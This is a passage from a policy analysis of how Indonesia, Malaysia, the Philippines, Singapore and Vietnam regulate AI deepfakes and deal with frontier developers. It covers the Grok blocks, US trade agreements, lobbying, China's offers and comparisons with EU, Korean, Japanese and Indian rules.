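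In January 2026, three governments negotiated separately with the same company and accepted different assurances. A joint standard could set one test that a tool must pass before any government restores access. Members could also agree to act on each other's removal orders, so that a video hidden in Singapore would be hidden in Malaysia too.

The main obstacle to a regional rule is that ASEAN members disagree about what content is harmful. A broad rule against false AI content could give ASEAN's approval to removing political criticism, which Vietnam already treats as distortion or slander. Even laws on sexual images differ, because Indonesia prohibits pornography in general while Singapore's new Act depends on consent. A rule limited to sexual images made or shared without consent would avoid much of this dispute, since it would not require any state to permit other pornography.

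Another problem is that governments differ in how urgent they consider joint rules. Police in Laos and Cambodia have recorded almost no synthetic media cases, so their governments may see little need for such rules. Singapore, which chairs ASEAN in 2027, has prioritized AI adoption and cross-border data flows, according to *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026).

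Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines could start without the other eight ASEAN members by writing a shared set of test prompts in their own languages for image generators, running them every few months and publishing the results. This would not need a treaty, and the others could join later.

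## How these states influence frontier developers, and how they are pressed in return

If Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines ran shared tests on image generators, they could show that a tool can still be used to undress people in photographs, but only its developer could fix it. A developer's response depends on what it would lose by refusing and how much the government asks for. The easiest concession is usually a local filter, which changes the product for users in one country. Changing the product everywhere is harder, and changing how the company trains or releases its models is usually hardest.

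| Channel | What a developer would lose by refusing | What the channel could change |
|---|---|---|
| Access to users | Sales and future customers in one country | Usually a local filter |
| App stores, telecom companies and local offices | Easy routes to phone users; safety from local prosecution | A local filter |
| Sites, power and chips | Computing capacity in a convenient place | Security and reporting at the site |
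| Testing, public contracts and investment | Expertise in local languages, a government customer | Safety training in those languages |
| Acting before larger states | Time to prepare for the same demand elsewhere | The global product, if larger states follow |

### Access to users

The four states have about 320 million internet users, nearly two-thirds of them in Indonesia, and AI companies clearly want these users. In August 2025 Indonesia was one of five countries where Google offered students a free year of its paid AI plan. The next month OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, a cheap subscription, in Indonesia for Rp75,000 a month, about US$4.50.

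Current revenue is a weaker source of influence. If one in a hundred Indonesian internet users paid that price for a year, OpenAI would collect about US$108 million, less than 1% of the roughly US$13 billion it took in 2025. Use is also uneven. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that people in Indonesia used Claude about a third as much as expected for the size of the country's working-age population, while people in Singapore used it about 4.6 times as much as expected.

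Two figures indicate the size of Malaysia's digital market, though both include much more than AI, such as streaming and cloud computing. *Malaysia’s Barriers to U.S. Digital Service Suppliers* (2025), by the American technology industry association CCIA, puts US digital services exports to Malaysia at US$2.6 billion in 2023. *Malaysia-US Trade Deal* (Wong, 2025) reports that Malaysia's tax on digital services raised RM1.6 billion in 2024, which implies taxable sales of RM20–27 billion at rates of 6–8%.

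A developer shut out of Indonesia for a long time would therefore lose mainly future customers. Blocks as short as those on Grok cause little loss now or later.

### Why leaving or geoblocking limits the threat

A bigger market makes a developer more likely to stay in a country but does not by itself make it change its global product. Suppose a government demands a change that would cost US$50 million to apply everywhere or US$1 million to apply through a local filter, while leaving the country would cost US$100 million. The developer will build the filter, and it would do the same if the market were worth US$1 billion. It will change the global product only if the government rejects a local filter or the filter is harder to build than a general fix.

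Companies have also withheld products from larger markets. Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada since 2023 to avoid paying publishers under a new law. In 2024 it withheld its multimodal Llama models from the European Union, citing regulatory uncertainty.

A local filter may be enough for content that is illegal only in one country. But because it depends on where the user is, it does little to stop a stranger in Texas from altering a photograph of a woman in Malaysia. Governments that want to protect their residents from sexual deepfakes therefore need a global limit on editing pictures of real people. X adopted such a limit for the Grok account, though probably not because of the Southeast Asian blocks alone.

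### App stores, telecom companies and local offices

Singapore can order an app store to remove an app locally. The developer would lose its easiest route to phone users there, but its website would remain available. Only Apple and Google could remove the app worldwide, as campaigners asked them to do with Grok.

Telecom companies also distribute AI products. In 2025 Singtel offered customers in Singapore a free year of Perplexity, an AI search service. Regulators license telecom companies and could press them to stop promoting an unsafe tool, although there is no public case of this in the region.

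A local office would give a government more influence over a company, because officials could summon or prosecute the staff there. Indonesia's communications ministry is reviewing rules that could require global platforms to open one, according to Antara News' *Indonesia may require global digital platforms to open local offices* (2026). A local office would make it harder for a company to ignore a justified order about deepfakes, but also harder to refuse an order to remove criticism, so it would be safer if an independent body reviewed such orders first.

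### Sites, power and chips

Singapore and Malaysia have secured billions of dollars from technology firms seeking to build cloud and AI infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programmes* (2026). In 2024 Microsoft pledged US$1.7 billion for Indonesia and US$2.2 billion for Malaysia. Governments have the most influence before they approve a site, although the company can still choose another country then. Once the company has built a data centre, it cannot move it, but it can run its models elsewhere.

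Singapore has shown that a government can attach conditions to scarce land and power. It paused new data centres in 2019 and in 2023 allocated about 80 megawatts to four applicants, chosen partly for their energy efficiency. In Malaysia, the state of Selangor asked data-centre investors to pledge 30% local content within three years. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a US trade group, wants that policy withdrawn or revised. Neither government's conditions dealt with AI safety, but a government could use the same method to require developers to protect their models from theft or report security breaches.

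A Southeast Asian government could not do much about training, because American frontier developers train their largest models mostly in the United States. Data centres in Southeast Asia are more useful for answering users' requests quickly, and a developer could usually serve those users from a neighbouring country, with some delay.

Malaysia needs the best AI chips for its data centres, and the United States controls their export. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship American AI chips, while Washington was worried about their diversion to China.

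### Testing, public contracts and investment

Developers have reason to cooperate with Singapore's testers, who can find failures in languages that the developers' own staff may not speak. A company that refused would lose that help and still face most of the scrutiny, since anyone can test a public chatbot or a downloadable model. The tests could persuade a developer to improve its safety training in Malay. They are less likely to delay a release, because Singapore has no priority access to unreleased models under its agreement with Anthropic.

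The agreements that frontier developers and their platforms have made with governments in the region differ mainly in whether the company was under pressure:

| Date, 2026 | Parties | What the company gave | What the government gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | xAI and the Philippines | Promise to disable deepfake features and exclude pornography | Restored access to Grok |
| January | X and Malaysia | Confirmation that safeguards were in place | Restored access to Grok |
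| February | X and Indonesia | Written commitment to concrete steps | Restored access, with conditions |
| June | Microsoft and Singapore | Cooperation on testing | Cooperation on testing |
| October | Anthropic and Singapore | Technical exchanges on evaluating its models | Technical exchanges on evaluating its models |

Singapore offered its testers' expertise. It is also a customer of Anthropic and, through the state fund GIC, a shareholder. A shareholder can raise safety concerns privately, but it also profits when the company sells more. Whether GIC has discussed safety with Anthropic is unconfirmed.

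### Acting before larger states

A small state can have more effect if larger ones soon make the same demand. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline in Italy for about a month. OpenAI restored the service with clearer privacy information, an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training, which slightly affected how the company trained its models.

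Italy was applying EU-wide data protection law, so OpenAI could expect the same demand from other member states. Indonesia's rules on pornography apply only in Indonesia, and ASEAN has no shared law to enforce. In the Grok case, France had opened an investigation a week before Indonesia's block, and there is no evidence that larger states followed Indonesia's lead.

### American lobbying in Indonesia and Malaysia

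By June 2026 Komdigi had sent its two draft presidential regulations on AI to the State Secretariat, the office that prepares documents for the president. *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (Juwita, 2026) reported that American technology companies were putting pressure on the government. Wahyudi Djafar, who wrote parts of the roadmap regulation and sits on the government's AI task force, told Reuters that companies including Meta, IBM and Microsoft had already contributed to it.

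It is hard to tell what the companies changed, since the Indonesian government already wanted foreign investment. In the draft, the government estimates that AI could add US$366 billion to the country's economy by 2030. Comparing successive drafts, which the government could publish, would give the best evidence of the companies' influence.

Torres and Llewellyn (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, want AI rules that match the risk, focus on capabilities and depend on a system's intended use. They oppose "prescriptive mandates that stifle innovation". They also present AI policy as a test of Indonesia's bid to join the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies in which the United States, though not the Chamber, has a vote on membership.

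Proportionate rules are sensible, but intended use is a poor guide to a general-purpose product such as an image generator. Its capabilities are a better guide, and the Chamber does not explain what should happen when capabilities and intended use conflict.

Companies are also contesting a revision of Indonesia's copyright law that would make platforms pay news organisations for displaying their work and would set rules on AI, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Meta e TikTok se unem ao Google contra mudanças na lei* (2026). Meta and TikTok joined Google's opposition in November, as Milwaukee Sun's *Tech platforms push back on Indonesia's news payment plan* also reported. They argue that charging for shared news could reduce access to information and publishers' income. The threat is credible because Meta blocked news in Canada rather than pay publishers there.

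Indonesia could become the first country in Southeast Asia to include AI in its copyright law, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia's planned copyright law puts Google, AI platforms on notice* (2026). If the final text covers the works that developers use for training, it would regulate a choice that most of the region's rules do not address. Even then, a court in Jakarta would struggle to establish which works a company in California had used.

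In October 2025, CCIA called for Malaysia to repeal social media licensing and provisions that make platforms liable for users' posts, including section 233. It also sought limits on measures to promote "AI sovereignty", meaning national control over AI. Malaysia did not concede the main points. In January 2026 it treated all the large platforms as licensed, and MCMC relied on section 233 against X and xAI.

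### Digital rules in the American trade agreements

Malaysia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States on 26 October 2025, and Indonesia signed a similar one on 19 February 2026. In return for a 19% ceiling on US reciprocal tariffs, with exemptions for some goods, each accepted limits on how it regulates digital services:

| Subject | Malaysia | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| US digital services | No discriminatory measures, but an explicit right to regulate in the public interest | No discriminatory measures, without that explicit right |
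| Technology and source code | No forced transfer or access as a condition of doing business; exceptions include specific investigations | Same rule, with fewer exceptions |
| Digital trade agreements with other countries | Consult the US first if essential US interests are at risk | Communicate with the US first in the same case |
| US export controls | Align with all unilateral controls in force | Align through its domestic regulatory process |
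| Notice to end the agreement | 180 days | 30 days |

The clauses on discrimination would allow most AI safety rules. A labelling duty that covers Chinese and American companies equally is not discriminatory on its face. A footnote in the Malaysian agreement also confirms the right to regulate in the public interest (The American Presidency Project, 2025).

Compulsory testing before release is a harder case. Under both agreements, neither state may make American companies "provide access to a particular technology" as a condition of doing business. A developer could argue that this prohibits a law requiring it to give officials a model before selling it. The exception for investigations and inspections mentions source code and algorithms, but not model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. A government could reduce the legal risk by asking for test results, or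 by testing the model through the same interface that customers use.

In an annex, Malaysia also promised to stop requiring American social media and cloud companies to pay 6% of revenue into a fund for telecom services in underserved areas, and to regulate them transparently and impartially. It would also repeal or permanently suspend an order to redirect internet directory requests. Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade including cybersecurity* confirms this last commitment.

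When a provider blocks a site by altering its own directory, customers can often get round the block by using a directory run by Google or Cloudflare. In 2024 MCMC ordered providers to redirect those requests to local directories, but the government reversed the order after a public backlash, according to Wong. The agreement would make that reversal permanent. Blocks like the one on Grok would remain easier to evade, but Malaysians would also keep some protection against censorship.

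Indonesia promised to publish proposed regulations and let foreign and domestic parties comment, according to the text in Niaga.Asia's *Dokumen Perjanjian RI dan AS* (2026). This would give American companies a formal way to influence AI rules. But Meta, IBM and Microsoft have already had a role in the drafting, so publication might help Indonesian victims' groups more, because they could then read the text before the president signs it.

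### Are the trade agreements in force?

Neither agreement appears to be in force. Each takes effect only after both governments confirm that they have finished their domestic procedures and a further 60 days have passed for Malaysia, or 90 for Indonesia. The tariffs lost their legal basis on 20 February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not impose them under an emergency powers law.

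Malaysia had not ratified its agreement. Johari Ghani, the trade minister, declared it "null and void" on 16 March, then appeared to retreat the next day, according to Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs*. At that point neither government had sent formal notice ending it, according to RANE's *Kuala Lumpur declares trade deal null and void* (2026). Fulcrum notes that the digital and security clauses were not based on the emergency law and arguably survive.

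Both sides still refer to the agreement. At the ASEAN summit on 17 November, President Trump listed Malaysia and Indonesia among countries that had signed trade agreements with him, according to Astro Awani's *Trump puji kerjasama Anwar, iktiraf perjanjian Malaysia-AS* (2026). Nine days later, Johari said talks would continue into the first quarter of 2027 to keep total tariffs within the agreed 19%. Washington had mentioned a range of 18–25%, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026).

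Indonesia has not confirmed that it has completed its procedures for the trade agreement with the United States, and its House of Representatives wants a thorough review, according to *US Indonesia Trade Deal*, an analysis by the law firm DFDL. The government had said it would consult the House as part of those procedures (Cabinet Secretariat of Indonesia, *Indonesia, US Reach Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*).

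The commitments can affect tariffs before they are binding. In July 2026 the United States imposed a 10% duty on Indonesian goods over forced labour. DFDL explains that Indonesia avoided a 12.5% rate because it had promised in the agreement to ban imports made with forced labour. Malaysia's 10% rate also depended on promised labour reforms (Yusof, 2026, *Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived*). The United States could use tariffs to reward or punish digital rules in the same way. DFDL points out that the Indonesian agreement has no binding arbitration, so the United States could decide for itself whether an Indonesian AI rule was discriminatory and raise tariffs in response.

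There is no public evidence that Washington threatened tariffs over the Grok blocks or deepfake rules. But Malaysia's government expects to introduce its AI bill in early 2027, while the tariff talks are still under way. Ministers may weaken a clause they expect American negotiators to oppose, even if nobody asks them to.

### China's offers

In July 2026 Indonesia decided to join a new China-led AI body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *Indonesia walks AI tightrope between China, US* (Indra and Tasyarani, 2026) reported that the government insisted it would keep working with both countries. Membership could give Indonesia a say in China's proposals for AI governance. It is unconfirmed whether it also gives Indonesia funding, access to Chinese developers' unreleased models, or any power over those developers.

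Chinese open-weight models are probably the more useful offer for now. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own computers, so the developer cannot switch off those copies, raise their price or withdraw them from Indonesia. Open models from outside China can provide the same independence, and Singapore's SEA-LION models build on ones from Google and Meta as well as Alibaba.

Open-weight models make misuse harder for governments to control, however, because the developer cannot fix a copy on a blackmailer's computer as xAI could fix Grok. American chip controls still affect countries that use these models, since running the best ones for many users takes powerful computers. The developer can also stop releasing new versions.

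Chinese alternatives may persuade Washington and American companies to offer Southeast Asian governments better terms. On the day of the November summit, Trump offered ASEAN cooperation on superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities, according to Astro Awani. But that offer was not a safety concession, and there is no clear case of a developer changing a model because a Southeast Asian government threatened to choose a Chinese one.

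### Frontier risks outside the region's reach

No binding rule in the four states requires frontier developers to test models before release for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Vietnam's law does not classify a general-purpose model until it is part of a particular system, and Singapore's advice on testing is voluntary. Vietnam's incident reports can cover loss of control, but only after a system has caused trouble. None of these rules applies to a powerful model that a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou uses only internally.

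The region's AI laws also set no standard for protecting model weights. Someone who stole them could run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to remove its safeguards. No removal order or access block could undo the theft. General cybersecurity laws may apply to a data centre that stores a copy, but they do not specify how well a developer must protect it against its own staff or a foreign intelligence service.

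If the agreements took effect and Washington restricted exports of advanced model weights, the clauses on American export controls would require Malaysia and Indonesia to align with that policy. Their officials would then enforce a rule that Washington had written mainly for its own security.

Malaysia and Singapore have a more direct option because companies want to build data centres there. They could require any operator that stores a frontier model's weights to pass an independent security inspection and report attempted thefts. A developer might then store its weights elsewhere, so the two governments would do better to agree on the same requirement before either introduces it.

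## What the region's approach means for AI rules elsewhere

Commentators have drawn four lessons from Southeast Asia: that older laws are enough to deal with AI harms, that European rules are spreading, that governments are using AI safety to justify censorship, and that a patchwork of rules will hurt small firms. More than one could be true. Vietnam, for example, could copy Europe's law and still use it against critics.

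### Acting on specific harms without an AI law

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok under laws that did not mention AI. In *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Trajano concludes that "meaningful AI regulation need not wait for comprehensive frameworks".

The blocks support her point about speed. Indonesia acted ten days after the surge in sexualised images began. The EU already had an AI law but had to amend it to ban AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

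It is less clear that the older laws solved the problem, because larger governments were also pressing xAI and Grok's app could still make sexual content when Malaysia restored access. Trajano also recommends that governments go beyond those laws and expect risk assessments, safety features built into image tools, and talks with regulators before a launch.

A judgment in MCMC's planned case against X and xAI would clarify how far section 233 reaches, but none appears to be public. Trajano's argument would be much stronger if access blocks and removal orders also stopped the operator of a "nudifying" app who had no investors or reputation to protect.

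### Is the region copying Europe?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through the size of the EU's market. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) illustrates its two forms with Guatemalan companies. Those that want to sell in Europe follow EU rules voluntarily, which is the de facto effect. They may then lobby their own government to impose the same rules on local competitors, which produces the de jure effect.

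Vietnam's AI law is the main evidence that EU rules are shaping AI regulation in Southeast Asia. *Vietnam's first standalone AI law*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, calls the law "a clear manifestation of the Brussels effect". According to Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, the region has adapted the EU's risk-based approach more than any other foreign model, while China's has gained little traction. Thailand began drafting an AI law from the EU template in 2023, but the work stalled for two years because the draft needed adapting to local conditions.

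Vietnam's AI law resembles the EU's, but this does not show that the EU's market caused the copying. *Vietnam’s New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* (Le, 2026) reports that local technology companies complained about the burden, which is not what companies do when they want European rules at home. It also quotes a Vietnamese official as saying that the law was meant to be safer than South Korea's and to promote development as Japan's does. Trade is a more plausible motive. MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam’s AI Law signal a new model of AI governance* suggests that Vietnam wanted to remain a credible partner under its free trade agreement with the EU. It also argues that Vietnam borrowed the EU's structure and vocabulary without its institutions, leaving much more to the discretion of ministers.

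*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes both sides of a separate dispute about whether AI companies will apply EU rules worldwide. On one side, a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give the full documentation only to European customers, so it has little reason to extend European standards. On the other, some of the EU's safety measures for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market is expensive. One way to find out would be to compare what a developer gives start-ups in Hanoi and Berlin.

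Meanwhile, the first formal amendments to the EU's AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products to August 2028. By October 2026 only one of the overdue technical standards for high-risk systems was ready, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time.

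The delay weakens the claim that companies are exporting European practice on high-risk systems, because most of the EU's rules for those systems do not yet apply. It has less effect on the claim that governments copy the EU's text, since Vietnam passed its law after the European Commission had proposed the delay. But Vietnam's grace periods end before the EU's high-risk rules apply, so its inspectors will have few European standards or decisions to draw on. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports a wider concern that EU-style rules suit poorer countries badly because their economies, social norms and enforcement capacity differ.

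Malaysia's bill will be the next evidence of how closely the region is following Europe. If the bill still bases its classes on intent to cause harm, the region will have more of Europe's terms in common than its rules.

### Is AI safety becoming an excuse for censorship?

Digital-rights groups argue that governments are using the threat of deepfakes and scams to make state control of online speech seem normal. The strongest evidence is from Vietnam, which in December 2025 sentenced Le Trung Khoa, a Berlin-based journalist, to 17 years in prison in his absence for posts against the state. Le says the indictment cited deepfakes of party and government leaders.

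Vietnam's new cybersecurity law also cut the time platforms have to remove content in urgent cases from 24 hours to six, according to *Vietnam Tightens Online Speech Controls as Cyber Law Takes Effect* (Alam, 2026). The Ministry of Public Security's newspaper compared the law to the EU's Digital Services Act and Australia's online safety agency. A representative of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, told Alam that the comparison was not fully accurate because the laws differ in purpose and safeguards. She is right about the safeguards, since Vietnamese users have no independent body to appeal to. The comparison also shows how an authoritarian government can use democratic countries' rules to defend its own.

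Malaysia's case is more mixed. ARTICLE 19's *International Human Rights Day 2025* (2025) describes an injunction that MCMC won against Telegram as a worrying precedent for censoring political speech, but MCMC at least had to go to a judge, which it does not have to do for its informal requests.

Ten groups wrote to ASEAN in March 2026 to object that its guideline on regulating platforms recommends time limits for removing illegal content and relies heavily on government notices (Open Net, *SEA NGOs show concerns to ASEAN on censorship and surveillance*, 2026). They added that government orders accounted for only 0.00015% of removals under the EU's Digital Services Act. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the total includes the huge number of posts that platforms remove under their own rules.

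The use of laws on online content to punish jokes and criticism did not begin with AI and is not confined to Southeast Asia. Vietnam's first cybersecurity law dates from 2018, and officials there fined someone in June 2026 over pictures joking that drying rice had turned into popcorn in a heatwave. Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, the annual internet freedom survey by the American organisation Freedom House, reports that police in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí used a new law on AI impersonation to arrest two online journalists who had reported on a video accusing the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated. There is no sign that Mexico took the idea from Southeast Asia.

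Governments could answer the critics by publishing each removal order with its reasons and recording whether the content was AI-made. If most orders issued in the name of AI safety concerned fraud and sexual images, the critics' case would be weaker. Some groups go further and want the power to make rules to be shared. *Resources of Safeguarding Our Information Ecosystem*, from Sinar Project, a Malaysian group that promotes open government, includes a proposal for "co-regulation", under which neither platforms nor governments would decide alone.

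### Will different national rules hurt small firms?

The Tech for Good Institute's *Tech Governance in Southeast Asia Infographic* describes six Southeast Asian countries moving from frameworks towards enforceable technology rules at different speeds and in different ways. Trajano warns that unilateral decisions could leave global companies facing a patchwork of rules and vulnerable people exposed where protection is weakest.

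Fixed compliance costs are hardest on small firms. Suppose checking a product against one country's rules costs US$50,000. Checking it in all four countries would cost US$200,000, which is 20% of revenue for a start-up that earns US$1 million a year but 0.002% for a company that earns US$10 billion. Local companies in Vietnam told Le that the high-risk rules could delay products and burden start-ups. American industry groups make similar arguments, though their largest members can easily afford lawyers.

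So far the rules differ mostly in strictness and seldom contradict each other. An advertising agency that labels an AI-made video to Vietnam's standard can generally use it in the other three countries. But Singapore bans fakes of election candidates even when they are labelled. Small firms also avoid some of the heaviest duties. Malaysia's platform rules apply only from eight million users, guidance in Singapore and Indonesia carries no penalties, and Vietnam offers start-ups financial help.

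The compliance burden could grow if Malaysia's bill classifies the same product differently from Vietnam's law. ASEAN's new digital economy agreement might reduce the burden, depending on its text. Data on compliance costs by firm size would be useful, as would a count of products that companies launch in one member state but withhold from another. Neither appears to exist yet.

### How South Korea, Japan and India handle synthetic media

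South Korea's AI law was the first in any country to take full effect, in January 2026, according to The Star's *Vietnam AI law takes effect, first in South-East Asia* (2026). It requires AI companies to label generated content, while criminal law covers people who make or watch sexual deepfakes. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes research and use and sets no penalties. Vesteinsson reports that India's rules of February 2026 give platforms three hours to remove content the authorities flag, down from 36.

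| Country | Labels | Harmful synthetic media | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Required of AI companies | Crime to make, share, keep or knowingly watch a sexual deepfake | Prison for sexual deepfakes; fines of up to 30 million won (about US$20,000) for missing labels, after a grace period |
| Japan | No general duty | General laws on defamation and obscenity | None in the AI law |
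| India | Required of AI tools and platforms | Removal within three hours of an official order | Platform can lose its legal protection for users' posts |

India's rules are the closest to Southeast Asia's and carry the same risk of excessive removal. Vesteinsson notes that a three-hour deadline leaves platforms little time to assess a post, so they will tend to remove it. South Korea puts more weight on prosecuting individuals, and it bans AI-generated campaign videos for much longer before an election than Singapore does.

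None of the three blocked Grok. South Korea did stop new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek for about ten weeks in 2025 over privacy, so restricting access to an AI service is not unique to Southeast Asia. Governments elsewhere also rely on older regulators. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies that govern general-purpose AI in their 20 jurisdictions had mandates older than the technology. Southeast Asia stands out because governments there blocked a whole chatbot over sexual images, and because one small region contains systems as different as Vietnam's AI law and Singapore's agency for victims.

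### Coalitions of middle powers

Schwab and colleagues, who work with the AI governance programme of the non-profit Arcadia Impact, studied AI rules in 20 middle-power jurisdictions. A middle power is a state with real weight in its region or in diplomacy that is not a superpower and has no leading frontier developer. Singapore was the only Southeast Asian state included. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions covered at least three of four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required a developer to have its model evaluated.

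They propose that states close these gaps at home before they agree internationally on which capabilities to ban. A government could, for example, give its testing body the power to act on its findings. The more ambitious Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal by scientists, former politicians and others, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI uses and behaviours are too dangerous to allow. The Filipino journalist Maria Ressa announced the call at the United Nations.

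An agreement that constrained frontier developers would need a common test, access to models before release, secure facilities for testing them, and a joint response when a model failed. The joint response is the hardest part. Suppose a safety fix would cost a developer US$50 million, and each of four countries is worth US$15 million to it. If all four insist on the fix, refusing would cost the developer US$60 million, so it should comply. If one country accepts a cheap local filter instead, leaving the other three would cost the developer only US$45 million, which is less than the cost of the fix.

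Some researchers doubt that such coalitions can work. Schwab and colleagues cite Anton Leicht, who argues that middle powers' attempts to constrain frontier development are now counterproductive and that these countries should instead govern how people use AI. They also cite a study from the British think tank Chatham House, which predicts meaningful global coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis, partly because private companies hold the data on what their models can do. Both objections have merit, but a few governments could still share tests now, which would also prepare them for a crisis.

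No Southeast Asian government appears to have endorsed a binding coalition to constrain frontier developers. Singapore comes closest as a member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies. The network compares methods and runs joint tests, but it cannot stop a developer from releasing a model. Indonesia, by contrast, has chosen to join a new AI organisation led by China, which is home to frontier developers.

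### Summits and the United Nations

Southeast Asian states have taken part in the main international AI meetings but have not led negotiations on any binding AI treaty. Indonesia and Singapore were among about 60 signatories of the voluntary statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain declined to sign. The next summit, held in India in February 2026, also ended in a voluntary declaration.

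Singapore has had more influence on research. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 researchers, including some from American and Chinese institutions and leading AI companies. They agreed on the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for assessing AI risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of them after release. It doesn't bind any government or company, but few states could have got American and Chinese researchers to agree on a common agenda.

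Thailand hosted UNESCO's global forum on AI ethics in June 2025. That October, Hanoi hosted the signing of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, one of the two treaties behind Malaysia's Cybercrime Bill. Unlike the summit statements, the convention will bind the states that ratify it once 40 have done so. Rights groups had warned that its rules on exchanging electronic evidence could help governments pursue critics abroad, and the choice of Vietnam as host did not ease their concerns.

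In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which includes Ressa, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue is scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. Every Southeast Asian government can take part, but the dialogue's only output is a summary by its co-chairs. Binding rules have come from smaller groups. Schwab and colleagues note that no Southeast Asian state was among the 11 non-members that helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI.
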